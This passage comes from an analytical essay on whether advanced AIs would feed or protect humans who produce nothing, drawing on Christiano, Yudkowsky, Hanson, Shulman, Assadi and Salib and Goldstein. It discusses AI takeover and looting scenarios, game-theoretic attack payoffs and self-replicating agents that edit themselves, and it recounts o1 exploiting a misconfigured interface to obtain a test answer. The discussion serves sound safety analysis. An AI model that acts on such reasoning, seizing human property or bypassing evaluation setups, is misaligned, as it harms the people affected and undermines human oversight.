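The share needed is even larger for an economy on Earth. If output were a hundred times today's, supporting everyone would take 0.66 percent of it. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $1.1 billion. People do give away sums that large, but they do so deliberately.

The Arnault comparison shows that an agent won't necessarily provide something just because it would take a tiny share of its resources. It doesn't show that AIs won't care about humans, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He writes that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants. Yudkowsky also says that if someone could build an AI that wanted to keep humans alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to power their bodies.

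That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them, so the real requirement is much larger, but at 1 percent efficiency it is still only about one part in 2,000, not counting heating, transport and everything else people use. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping humans alive would take few resources, but disagree about whether AIs would want to do it.

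### Where the concern would come from

An agent trained by rewarding whatever raised its owners' profits might still come to care about people who can't pay, because training often produces motives that nobody intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and they ended up caring about stray dogs too. Similarly, an agent that spent years being rewarded for satisfying customers might come to want people to be satisfied, including people who aren't customers.

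Christiano finds one counterargument persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not intelligent enough to work out exactly when kindness would benefit them, so a general habit of kindness was useful. AI developers can keep training a system after it is intelligent enough to work this out. Christiano agrees that if kindness is a real handicap for long enough in training, an AI will eventually stop being kind.

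Training an agent to maximise profit will often penalise kindness. If a rent-collecting agent's score falls when it lets a widow off $500 of overdue rent, training will push it towards collecting the money. A gift of a billionth of its resources would be far too small to affect the score. Training could therefore easily remove the concern that would make the agent lenient towards the widow, but leave a fainter concern that shows only when helping takes almost none of its resources. The fainter concern would be enough for Christiano's argument about a civilisation spread across galaxies, but it would be of little use to someone who needs $10,000 a year from an economy ten times today's size.

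Yudkowsky argues that commercial pressure will also select against easygoing minds. His example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that was attempting a computer security test. The server it was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a bug. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface and started a new copy of the server with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky reasons that a company whose AI didn't try this hard would replace it with a more profitable one.

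This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes AI systems persistent, but a persistent system need not be indifferent to people. A famine-relief organiser can be as relentless as a rent collector. What agents do with money when profit conflicts with someone's welfare is partly an empirical question, and experiments on today's language models have begun to test it. Whether generous agents would survive competition with ungenerous ones is a separate question.

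### Caring about people as they are

An agent could care about something that resembles human welfare without caring about the people who exist. Suppose a retailer's agent comes to value high satisfaction scores for their own sake. It could feed a hungry man and ask him for a rating, or spend the same money on a million simulated customers who always give five stars. The simulated customers produce far more high scores, so the agent would choose them and leave the man hungry.

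Nate Soares of MIRI made this objection in reply to Redwood Research. He expects that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that keeping the people now alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy those preferences. In his earlier debate with Christiano, he argued that most of the very many ways to care about what weaker creatures want don't lead to good outcomes. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or try to satisfy a baby's preferences without letting the baby grow up.

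Christiano replies that helping somebody normally includes checking whether they want the help. If humans met a weaker species that could talk, and it hated what they proposed to do for it, most humans would try something else. An AI could notice that people object to being killed without having a complete theory of human flourishing. In response, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that such an AI might keep people alive but change them in some direction it preferred.

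Christiano's standard is encouraging because it would be fairly easy to meet for unproductive humans. A person who needs food can say so, and it is hard to get food badly wrong. The danger is greater with an agent that wants people to be more numerous and happy, healthier or more interesting, because keeping existing people alive is rarely the cheapest way to achieve any of these. The agent has to care about a particular person to feed them rather than replace them. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI makes someone into a very different person without their informed consent, or replaces them with a software copy that they wouldn't accept on reflection. By that definition, an agent that cares quite a lot about humanity could still kill most people by changing or replacing them.

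### Other urges of the powerful

Economic growth makes it cheap to act on other small motives besides charity. Powerful people sometimes enjoy having others at their mercy, and in an economy a hundred times larger they could afford this as easily as they could afford to feed those people. Critics of the optimistic case argue that if a few people or AIs held nearly all the power, some of the powerless would end up with kind patrons and many others with unkind ones.

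Human treatment of animals provides evidence for both sides. People pay for nature reserves and sanctuaries, which supports Christiano's claim that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. But they also keep enormous numbers of pigs and chickens in conditions that the animals would leave if they could. People do care about animals, but that concern gives way when it conflicts with a stronger desire. Christiano sets this problem aside by limiting his argument to AIs that have no spite and no other strong preference incompatible with human survival.

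The objection is most worrying where humans own the machines. The 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* would have ordinary human feelings, including vanity and resentment. An owner who liked power might well feed a whole town, since only living people can be ruled, but could demand obedience in return. This would be a success by the standard of a subsistence-cost calculation, because the residents would have enough to eat, even though they would have no way to refuse an order.

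It is less clear whether AIs would want to dominate anyone. Unlike humans, they did not evolve in groups where rank brought food and mates. But they learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about revenge and conquest, and if a jumbled mind probably contains a little kindness, it could contain a little cruelty too. Greenblatt estimates about an 8 percent chance that AIs' active wishes to kill or harm people would lead to many deaths. His estimate is low partly because he expects AIs, on reflection, to settle on wishes less specifically about the humans now alive, though the same reflection might weaken a specific wish to help them.

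An AI's fear of people could also outweigh its altruism. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that people would fight back rather than let industry kill them, so he expects an AI takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction. An agent with only a little kindness might feed a hungry crowd to keep it peaceful, but that kindness would be unlikely to restrain the agent if it saw the crowd as a serious threat.

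### One generous agent among many

Most of these arguments treat AIs as a single decision-maker. With many agents, some would probably care more than others, and one generous agent could be enough if its income were large enough. At a hundred times today's output, an agent with 1 percent of the world's income would receive $126 trillion a year. It could give every human $10,000 a year and keep about a third of its income. At ten times today's output, the same payments would take the entire income of an agent with 6.6 percent of the world's income.

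The generous agent would also have to buy food and housing in a world where other agents owned most of the land. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that feeding a person takes a fifth of a hectare and that solar panels would earn the landowner $50,000 per hectare each year. Profit-maximising owners would then charge at least $10,000 a year for each person's farmland. If this were added to the original $10,000, the bill would double to $166 trillion, more than the generous agent's whole income.

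The landowners would rent to a charity that outbid the solar company. If they acted together, they could raise the rent further, until it became cheaper for the charity to grow food indoors on its own land. Part of every gift to the hungry would then go to the landowners.

Some of what people need isn't for sale. The generous agent could buy a valley, plant wheat and build houses there, but the valley would still share its atmosphere with the rest of the planet. If other agents' factories heated the planet or their solar collectors blocked too much sunlight, the crops would fail there too. Greenblatt similarly argues that industrial expansion would go ahead if even some of the AIs wanted it, unless the AIs reached an agreement or the others actively fought to stop it. A generous agent that could neither reach an agreement nor fight the others would have to move its people into sealed shelters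 or pay every polluter to stop.

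## The case from minds that copy and edit themselves

If minds can run as software, the person who needs food and the agent that has the money could be copies of the same mind, rather than the separate parties discussed so far. A person with nothing to sell might become an upload, which is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human mind. She could then fork, which means copying a running mind so that two versions continue separately, and edit one fork until it earned enough to support both. An AI agent that cared about people might similarly edit one fork of itself to make money and leave another unedited to decide how to spend it.

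Both plans are reconstructions. Economists and AI researchers have argued for most of the individual steps, though usually to make some other point.

### A person who lives off her fork

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines that engineers learn to model small pieces of a brain, such as single cells, well enough to rebuild a whole brain in a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how the software works. The rebuilt mind, called an upload, would act like the person it came from and could do many of the same jobs.

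Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start without any of these. She might agree if she thinks the copy will find its life worth living. The copy could even start in debt, borrowing money to buy its computer and repaying the loan from its wages. It would need no childhood or law school, since it would already be a contract lawyer.

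For the worker with no savings, the plan would have five steps:

1. She becomes an upload.
2. She forks into an "original" and an "earner".
3. Somebody edits the earner so that it can do work that pays.
4. The earner makes more than it costs to run.
5. The earner sends the surplus to the original.

Hanson argues for the first two steps, and for the fourth as long as wages stay high enough. He says less about editing, because he assumes that nobody yet understands brains well enough to redesign them. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how people might improve uploads by trial and error. They could test different teaching methods, or software changes that imitate drugs and surgery, on thousands or millions of copies, then keep the best performers and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave copies impaired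 or mentally ill.

The fifth step is the reconstruction. In Hanson's example, the copy owns its wages and owes money only to whoever lent it the price of its computer. He allows that the original could be the lender and live on the repayments. But the worker has nothing to lend, so an outside investor would pay for the computer and collect the return. She could charge for permission to copy her, but only if someone particularly wanted her mind.

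A different rule about ownership could help her. One reader, commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI, proposes that the law treat all copies of a person as a single "citizen unit". Each unit would get a fixed number of votes and one basic income, and would have to support its own members. The earner's wages could then belong to a unit that included the original. Another reader asks how much a copy must change before it should be free to leave, and the first reader agrees that copies might need something like divorce. A heavily edited earner would have the strongest case for leaving and the most to gain from it.

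The earner might also pay because it wanted to. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A company could save an upload at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy an hour later. Most people would object to being that copy, but some think deletion is no worse than forgetting last night's party if a nearly identical copy carries on, and others would accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman adds that if A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A will probably want B and C to care equally about each other. So before she forks, the worker has a reason to make sure the earner will care about the original.

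It is much less clear that a superorganism would keep the original running. Its members accept deletion when someone else could make better use of the computer, and the original does no work. If she shared the group's aims, she ought to volunteer to be deleted. The plan needs an earner willing to make sacrifices for one particular idle person, which is a different motive from devotion to the group.

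### An agent that leaves one fork unedited

In the second plan, the AI agent that runs the freight company also cares whether people starve, so it turns down profitable contracts that would push up food prices. To avoid losing that profit, it forks. It edits one fork, the earner, to care only about the company's profit. It leaves the other, the spender, unchanged, and the spender uses the profit to feed people.

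A LessWrong post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, describes a small-scale version of the first part. An agent has $200 and an instruction to copy itself whenever its balance passes $150. It gives the copy $50, everything it has learned and any tools it wishes it had. It alters the copy instead of cloning itself exactly, because it has noticed that it keeps getting stuck while debugging. The story has no spender, and the copy has its own money.

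The freight plan works only if the spender controls the bank account. The earner then hands over the profit because the money belongs to someone else, as with Luna's shop, whether or not the earner cares about anyone. But an earner whose only final value is profit will count every payment to the spender as a loss, and will pay only as long as it can't find a way to keep the money. A milder edit would improve the earner's route planning without changing its concern for people. That earner would pay willingly, but it would also keep turning down the contracts.

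Shulman offers a way to keep forks loyal. The agent could test a saved version of the earner in staged situations, and replace the running earner with a copy of the tested version every Monday. No earner would then run for more than a week, which would limit value drift, an unintended change in what an agent or its successors want. The earner would lose whatever it had learned that week, unless the agent saved and tested a new version. But Shulman designed the method for copies that all have the same motives. Here the agent has deliberately given the two forks different motives, and replacing a greedy earner with an identical copy each week wouldn't make it more willing to pay.

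### What the edited fork would want

Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a reason to expect agents to edit themselves carefully. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. If an agent that loves books let someone change its goal to burning them, its future self would work against what it wants now, so it should refuse. The same reasoning suggests that an agent that cares about starving people will want any fork it creates to keep helping them, or at least to stay under the control of a fork that does.

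Omohundro admits some exceptions, most of them contrived. For example, an agent might deliberately acquire a taste for costly revenge and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking it. A more relevant exception, from Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, is that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, for instance to promote a marketer's products. A fork that could barely pay for its computer would be in that position. An employer might offer to keep it running on condition that it dropped its attachment to the original, and the fork might agree, since it couldn't help her if it were switched off.

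Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rational agents don't have to guard their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Before the change it is still doing what the goal requires, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one.

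Another participant puts the disagreement into two formulas. An agent might choose whatever maximises the expected value of

Σ V₀(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is what the agent values when it decides, and V_t is what it will value at time t. An agent that uses the first formula scores the whole future by its present concern for people, so a fork that lets them starve counts as a failure. An agent that uses the second would be glad to acquire goals that were easier to satisfy. Which kind developers will build is an open question, and Southan accepts that an AI might protect its goals for reasons that his argument doesn't touch.

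For the freight agent, the first formula seems the natural reading of "cares whether people starve". Someone who would solve the problem of hunger by taking a pill to stop caring about it doesn't care much about hungry people. But Omohundro's argument also applies to the earner. Once the agent has edited the earner to want only profit, the earner has the same reason to resist being edited back. Omohundro also expects copies to be surer of their own commitment to a goal than of anyone else's, so the earner may distrust the spender.

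A human upload would find it harder to protect her goals than an agent whose goals are clearly written down. Some people who have debated this online expect kindness to survive uploading, because a faithful copy would react to the world as the person would. That is plausible if the upload is only copied, but editing is riskier because nobody knows which parts of a brain produce kindness and which produce skill at contract law. If kindness depends on being able to recognise oneself in other people, an edited copy that thinks ten times as well might care about the original roughly as much as people care about insects. Adults do look after newborn babies, who are far less intelligent than they are, but evolution gave adults a strong urge to do so, and an editor looking for productivity might well remove it.

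Competition for work pushes in the same direction. Hanson expects the most successful uploads to have the values that bring the highest long-run return on investment, and to drop "frills" that don't make them more productive. Money sent to an idle original is a frill unless it buys something, such as her permission to make more copies. Some people reply that a generous agent can copy any rival's way of making money, a claim known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Shulman points out that rivals might adopt edits that raise output at some risk of insanity or changed values, and that others would then have to take the same risk or fall behind.

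To deal with changing values, Hanson proposes in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers's work on superintelligence, that the law let older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI will have good values. Under such a contract, the original would pay for the earner's computer, and the earner would agree to keep caring about her. The proposal suits people who have money when they fork. The worker without savings could offer only a share of the earner's future income, and she would need a court that enforced agreements between forks.

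### What is left after paying for the computer

Even a devoted earner can send only the money it has. Hanson's lawyer will agree to more copies as long as a copy can earn more than the lowest income she finds acceptable. Other lawyers might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones are enough to fill every vacancy, because each can be copied any number of times. Pay then falls towards the lowest amount any of them will take, and a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of one person. Shulman describes the same process in terms of costs. Making another copy is profitable while wages are higher than the rent on a computer, so copying continues until the two are equal.

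Suppose an earner costs $10,000 a year to run, including the rent on its computer, and the original also needs $10,000 a year. If each earner makes 5 percent more than its running cost, it has $500 left over, so the original needs twenty earners to support her. If she borrowed $100,000 at 10 percent to develop the edit that made them employable, the interest would take the entire surplus from all twenty. If she is an upload herself, she can save money by running more slowly. Assuming that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, $500 a year would pay for a twentieth of normal speed, and she would experience about 18 days in each calendar year.

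At 0 percent, every earner exactly covers its own costs. Twenty earners send the original nothing, and so do twenty million.

The second plan has the same problem on a larger scale. Giving everyone $10,000 a year would cost $83 trillion. To raise that from a 5 percent margin, the earners would have to be paid about $1,740 trillion, nearly 14 times this year's world output. Another reader of *Superintelligence 18* makes a similar point about selecting workers who would donate everything to their employer, writing that "there's not much to donate" when wages are near subsistence.

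A group of copies could stay profitable by limiting its numbers. Suppose that each copy of a brilliant engineer costs $10,000 to run, and that 1,000 copies can charge $15,000 each but 2,000 could charge only $10,000. The 1,000 copies would make a surplus of $5 million, enough to support 500 people, while the 2,000 would make none. Shulman thinks a superorganism could keep to this limit without help from the courts, because every member would want the group to profit. The plan works only if no other group can do the job equally well, so it suits copies with rare skills.

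The main difficulty for the worker with no savings is that, even if an edit can turn her into an excellent engineer, an investor has little reason to start with her when he can copy a brilliant engineer who needs no editing. Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Only those few dozen originals would then have any chance of living off their forks, and some of them were probably well paid already.

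She would also have to compete with AI. Hanson assumed that intelligent machines would be so hard to design that uploads would come first, and he expected the age of uploads to end once AI could do the same work on hardware that cost no more. If AI agents already do nearly all the work when uploading arrives, her earner may be paid less than it costs to run a human mind. It could compete better by discarding the parts of that mind that the work doesn't need, but at some point it would stop being a fork of her in any sense that helped her.

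When copies can do any job, wages are low and the surplus goes to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land, energy and computer chips. The freight agent could still feed people out of the return on its trucks and land, but an agent that owned the same things and never forked could give just as much, unless the edited earner managed them better.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines uploads that outsource their mental work piece by piece. An upload that can rent modules for arithmetic and language doesn't need either skill itself. Eventually it rents an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

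The result might be a rich and very clever economy of modules in which nobody is conscious, and so nobody's welfare matters. Bostrom compares the modules to companies, which people close without remorse when they no longer serve anyone. Such an economy would be worse than an earner that refuses to pay. The worker in the first plan might agree to every replacement because each one raised her household's income, until neither the earner nor the original was a person who could benefit from it.

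Bostrom presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out, not as a prediction. Mental modules might work well together only when fitted to one another, and the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. He also distinguishes two ways that minds with hobbies and friendships could lose to competitors. They might lose everything they own, or they might keep it while the rest of the economy grows around them. He considers even the second a disaster, because efficient but joyless agents would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. But a shrinking share of a growing economy would still be enough for somebody who only needs to be fed.

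He doubts that markets would secure even that for ever. Property rights may fail, and people who want such minds to survive may each leave others to pay for it. The values of the survivors may also change. Suppose that in each generation of copies 1 percent of spenders come to care only about profit, and none change back. After 100 generations, 37 percent of spenders would still feed people, and after 500 generations fewer than 1 percent would. Copies might make further copies within days, so 500 generations need not take long. Shulman's saved versions could prevent this, as long as every spender agreed to be restored, including those that no longer wanted to be.

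### People who cannot or will not be copied

Neither plan addresses whether everyone would want to become software. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that she would survive, and slightly fewer that she would die. Someone who believes she would die has good reason to refuse an upload procedure that destroys the brain. Hanson thinks early technology probably couldn't upload children, because it couldn't model how their brains develop.

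In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson wrote "vanishingly little" about the lives of biological humans in his later book on uploads, *The Age of Em*. Hanson does discuss them in the 1994 essay. He expects their wages to fall and total wealth to rise, so that people with diversified investments could stop working and still get richer. He advises readers to buy shares and property early. To help those who lose out, he would prefer governments to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, though he notes that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

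His advice helps the pensioner with shares, and the tax might help the citizen who has a vote but owns nothing. But copying could make that vote almost worthless. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needed it, and anyone born later would pay the market price. Ten billion humans could vote against this and lose by 10,000 to one. The citizen-unit proposal would give each family of copies a single vote, which would protect the humans for as long as the copies accepted the rule.

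## The case that AI agents would keep laws that protect humans

Hanson thinks AIs could keep obeying laws that protect humans even after becoming far more capable than humans. In 2009 he argued that people should care less about what future robots will want than about whether robots and humans will live under the same law.

Hanson asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. They would look for friends, cheap goods, employers who wanted their skills, and protection from thieves and murderers, though someone choosing a place to retire would care less about employers. Hardly anyone would compare survey data on the inhabitants' values, or look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people. Yet when Hanson asked his students in class what robots they wanted, most seemed to want roughly that kind.

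Hanson writes that once robots can do everything far better than people, all humans will be in the retiree's position, with few skills to sell. They could still live comfortably on what they own in a strange and very rich world, as long as the robots respect their property. He hopes the robots will, because they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

The comparison fits a pensioner who owns shares, but a worker with no savings would arrive in the retirement country without a pension. The law against murder would protect her from her neighbours, but property law wouldn't require them to feed her. She would depend on a benefit that legislators could lawfully cancel.

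One reader asked Hanson why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. This would be a serious objection if Hanson's argument depended on robots valuing the law, but they could also obey it to avoid punishment. A retiree's neighbours, for example, may leave her savings alone only because they would go to prison for taking them. When robots are stronger than any human police force, other robots would have to punish lawbreakers.

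### Why the strong might punish theft from the weak

Katja Grace, who wrote about trading with ants, used to doubt that law could restrain AIs much more powerful than humans. She partly changed her mind after working out why such AIs might enforce the law on one another.

Grace starts from a calculation about one AI and one human, but objects that there would be many of each. In the calculation, a powerful creature gains by robbing a person if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. An unproductive human would produce almost nothing, so an AI would gain by taking almost any property worth more than the cost of stealing it.

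In a group without law, where no one is stronger than everyone else combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting uses up resources that everyone could have enjoyed. Law can prevent this because nearly everyone commits in advance to siding with the victim. If a robot robs a widow, it has to face the other robots as well as her.

Grace gives two reasons why the other robots might keep this commitment, neither of which depends on human nature. One is that a conspiracy against a minority is hard to organise. The plotters need a majority, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them, since the law-keepers may also punish people who knew and stayed silent. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot. A plot that needs 50 recruits then has about a 61 percent chance of staying secret, and one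 that needs 500 has less than a 1 percent chance.

The other reason is fear of being next. If the plot succeeds, its members are left in a smaller group and have learned that a majority can loot a minority and get away with it. Each then expects the others to be more willing to join another plot. An agent that foresaw this might refuse to join the first one, even if it cared nothing for the victims.

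Humans may also keep the law because they pity one another or copy what others do, and AIs might do neither. Grace tries to separate the effect of law from these motives by considering criminals, unpopular foreigners and hated minorities, whom many people would rob without much guilt. She thinks these groups often fare terribly, but usually much better than they would without law. She says she hasn't looked into this closely, so it is weak evidence for such an important claim.

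On her account, human weakness matters less than how power is spread among the strong. A million robots of similar strength could protect a powerless human population, because it would be hard to turn most of them against the law at once. Three robots that together were as strong as everybody else could unite against the law much more easily, and a single robot stronger than all the rest combined could ignore it.

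### AIs with something to lose

An AI that owns nothing would lose little if property rights collapsed. Guive Assadi therefore proposes in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs should be allowed to own property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company that Barnett and colleagues write for. Under his proposal, AIs with stable goals could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and hold shares or land. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips, and it would then want courts to protect its investments.

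Assadi illustrates the idea with Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the wealth, and they would win any war over it. He accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that seizing Alaskans' property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, so even the winners would find less to buy.

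In an interview on episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, he points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A world war and a civil war did some of that damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people whose work was needed. If AIs took a block of flats from a retired landlord, the flats and the AI that managed them would still be there.

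The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, argues that property rights are useful because they encourage useful agents to work, so AIs could take these rights away from humans who do nothing useful without alarming anyone who does. If Alaskans lost their rights, other Americans could easily imagine being next because they are in a similar position, but a superhuman AI has no such similarity to a human who produces nothing.

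Assadi answers that an AI agent will itself be unproductive one day. Suppose that humans have stopped working and that three generations of AI, A, B and C, do all the jobs. The A models are the least capable, and they know that newer models will eventually make them useless too. They will then live on their savings, just as humans do. A rule of "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" would be bad for anyone who expected to stop working.

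This step is important because it could protect humans who own things but produce nothing. But it works only for AIs that expect to keep owning property after they become obsolete. The agent that runs the freight company might not mind being replaced if its replacement would use the same trucks to pursue the same profit. It would have a reason to oppose the rule only if the whole company might one day fall behind.

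Assadi thinks that even AIs good enough never to become obsolete would still depend on weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher pay if they expected to be robbed. Filan suggests that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own machines first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. Much then depends on how easily the weaker AIs could wreck computers that their attackers want intact, which both men treat as an open question.

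Assadi accepts that humans would still be at risk under his proposal. He guesses that the risk of something like extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI rapidly outstrips everyone else, since an agent that can do everything by itself has no reason to care about precedent.

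### How much fear would be enough

A small model shows how strong the fear of being next has to be. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs consider taking the humans' share and dividing it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth W would then have W/(1 − h). But the theft sets a precedent, which adds a probability p that this AI will later lose everything. If it cares only about its expected wealth, it will refuse when

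(1 − p) · W/(1 − h) < W

which simplifies to p > h.

If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, stealing it and sharing it out would make each AI about 1 percent richer, so an added risk of more than 1 percent is enough to deter the theft. If humans own 0.01 percent, an added risk of more than one in 10,000 is enough. Humans therefore become safer as their share shrinks, provided the AIs' fear doesn't shrink too. But they could also become very poor. At a hundred times today's output, 1 percent of world income would give each human about $15,000 a year, while 0.01 percent would give only about $150.

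The formula describes a theft that all the AIs join. An AI stealing alone would be much more tempted. If it held 0.1 percent of all wealth and could seize the humans' 1 percent, it would become eleven times as rich, and only a chance of at least 91 percent of losing everything would deter it. Ordinary policing has to deal with lone thieves, and fear of precedent matters for plots that the police themselves would join.

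Human resistance would also help deter the AIs from taking human property. If fighting the humans destroyed 1 percent of everything the AIs would own afterwards, the AIs would only break even by taking a 1 percent share, even if they didn't fear setting a precedent. Assadi notes that weak groups, such as insurgents, have often inflicted large losses on those who defeated them, though he doesn't rely on this point.

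The added risk p is the chance that looting ever spreads to AIs multiplied by the chance that a particular AI would then be among the victims. Suppose the world contains many kinds of AI, as well as some human uploads and many firms owned jointly by humans and AIs, so that nobody can tell where looting would stop. If the two chances are 10 percent and 20 percent, p is 2 percent, which deters the theft in both cases.

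Now suppose that everyone can easily tell humans from AIs. That distinction can serve as a Schelling point, an option that agents settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. AIs could easily settle on robbing only humans, because humans are born rather than built and are easy to recognise. If the chance that looting spreads to AIs falls to 0.01 percent, p falls to 0.002 percent. The AIs would then rob humans who owned 1 percent of everything, or even 0.01 percent. Humans would be safe only if they owned less than 0.002 percent.

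A clear line between humans and robots also makes the conspiracy easier. Grace points out that agents who share an expectation have less need to recruit one another, so there may be nothing to report. She would like to blur the line with a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and with trade and friendship across every boundary. She thinks it would be terrible to design separate laws for the two groups.

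A line between those who work and those who don't would be less dangerous for humans than a line between humans and AIs, because it would put humans on the same side as retired AIs. But AIs might still choose the line between humans and AIs, since it is easier to see.

### What the law says now

Present law distinguishes clearly between humans and AIs, because it treats AIs as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that an AI system has no rights or duties of its own, however capable it is. Like other software, it belongs to its creator or a later owner. The owner may copy, restrict, change or delete it, and the courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes. An AI cannot hold property or enforce a contract in its own name. For example, the lease on the shop in San Francisco was signed by Andon Labs, not Luna.

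Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also worked on the proposal for A-corps. In another podcast interview, episode 44 of AXRP (2025), Salib says that treating AIs as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Non-humans can have legal rights, since corporations already make contracts, own land and sue.

Salib and Goldstein explain the danger with a simple game between humans and AIs whose goals partly conflict with human goals. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them to want something else. For AIs, it means anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

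| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

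Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order follows from assumptions about war, such as that attacking is better than being attacked. The two authors say different assumptions would produce different games, and that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They argue that several ways out would fail. Threatening AIs with punishment adds no deterrent when they already expect humans to delete them. A promise not to delete them isn't believable, because keeping it would hurt humans about as much as it helped the AIs. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't be left to sue.

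But courts can enforce small contracts. Humans might supply AIs with computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and both would be better off. If AIs had the right to make such contracts, own property and sue for damages, a long series of trades could be worth more to them than victory over humans.

Suppose trade would eventually bring each side an extra 2,500 (a made-up number) if both stayed peaceful. Peace would then be worth 5,500 to the AIs, more than the 5,000 they could get by attacking peaceful humans. But an AI that expected humans to attack would still do better by fighting. In this version of the game, rights make peace stable once each side trusts the other to keep it, but they don't create that trust.

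### Gains from trade with people who make nothing

The extra 2,500 has to come from something humans sell. If AIs want nothing from humans, they gain nothing from trade, and attacking is again worth more than peace. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that a key question was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods.

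Humans might keep a comparative advantage and still be in danger. The chair maker whose work was worth a cent an hour had one, but an AI would lose very little by giving up her chairs and taking the land under her workshop. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of moderate power, and accept that much stronger AIs might not need anything from humans or risk anything by attacking them.

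The game also treats humanity as a single player, but an AI could keep trading with a surgeon while taking a retired bus driver's house. The surgeon's skill protects the bus driver only if the surgeon would stop working for the AI in protest, or if other AIs enforce a law that covers both people.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a more powerful and less caring AI. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson examines when the AI would hold back from taking everything, in four cases that get steadily worse for humans.

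In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI, so it buys the zinc rather than stealing it as long as they are sure to punish theft. This protects people's property whether or not they work. But Thompson notes that humans will not punish a theft if doing so costs more than the theft did. A pensioner with a few shares might therefore get less protection than a mining company.

Next, he supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. Its victims can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it takes less in order to keep them.

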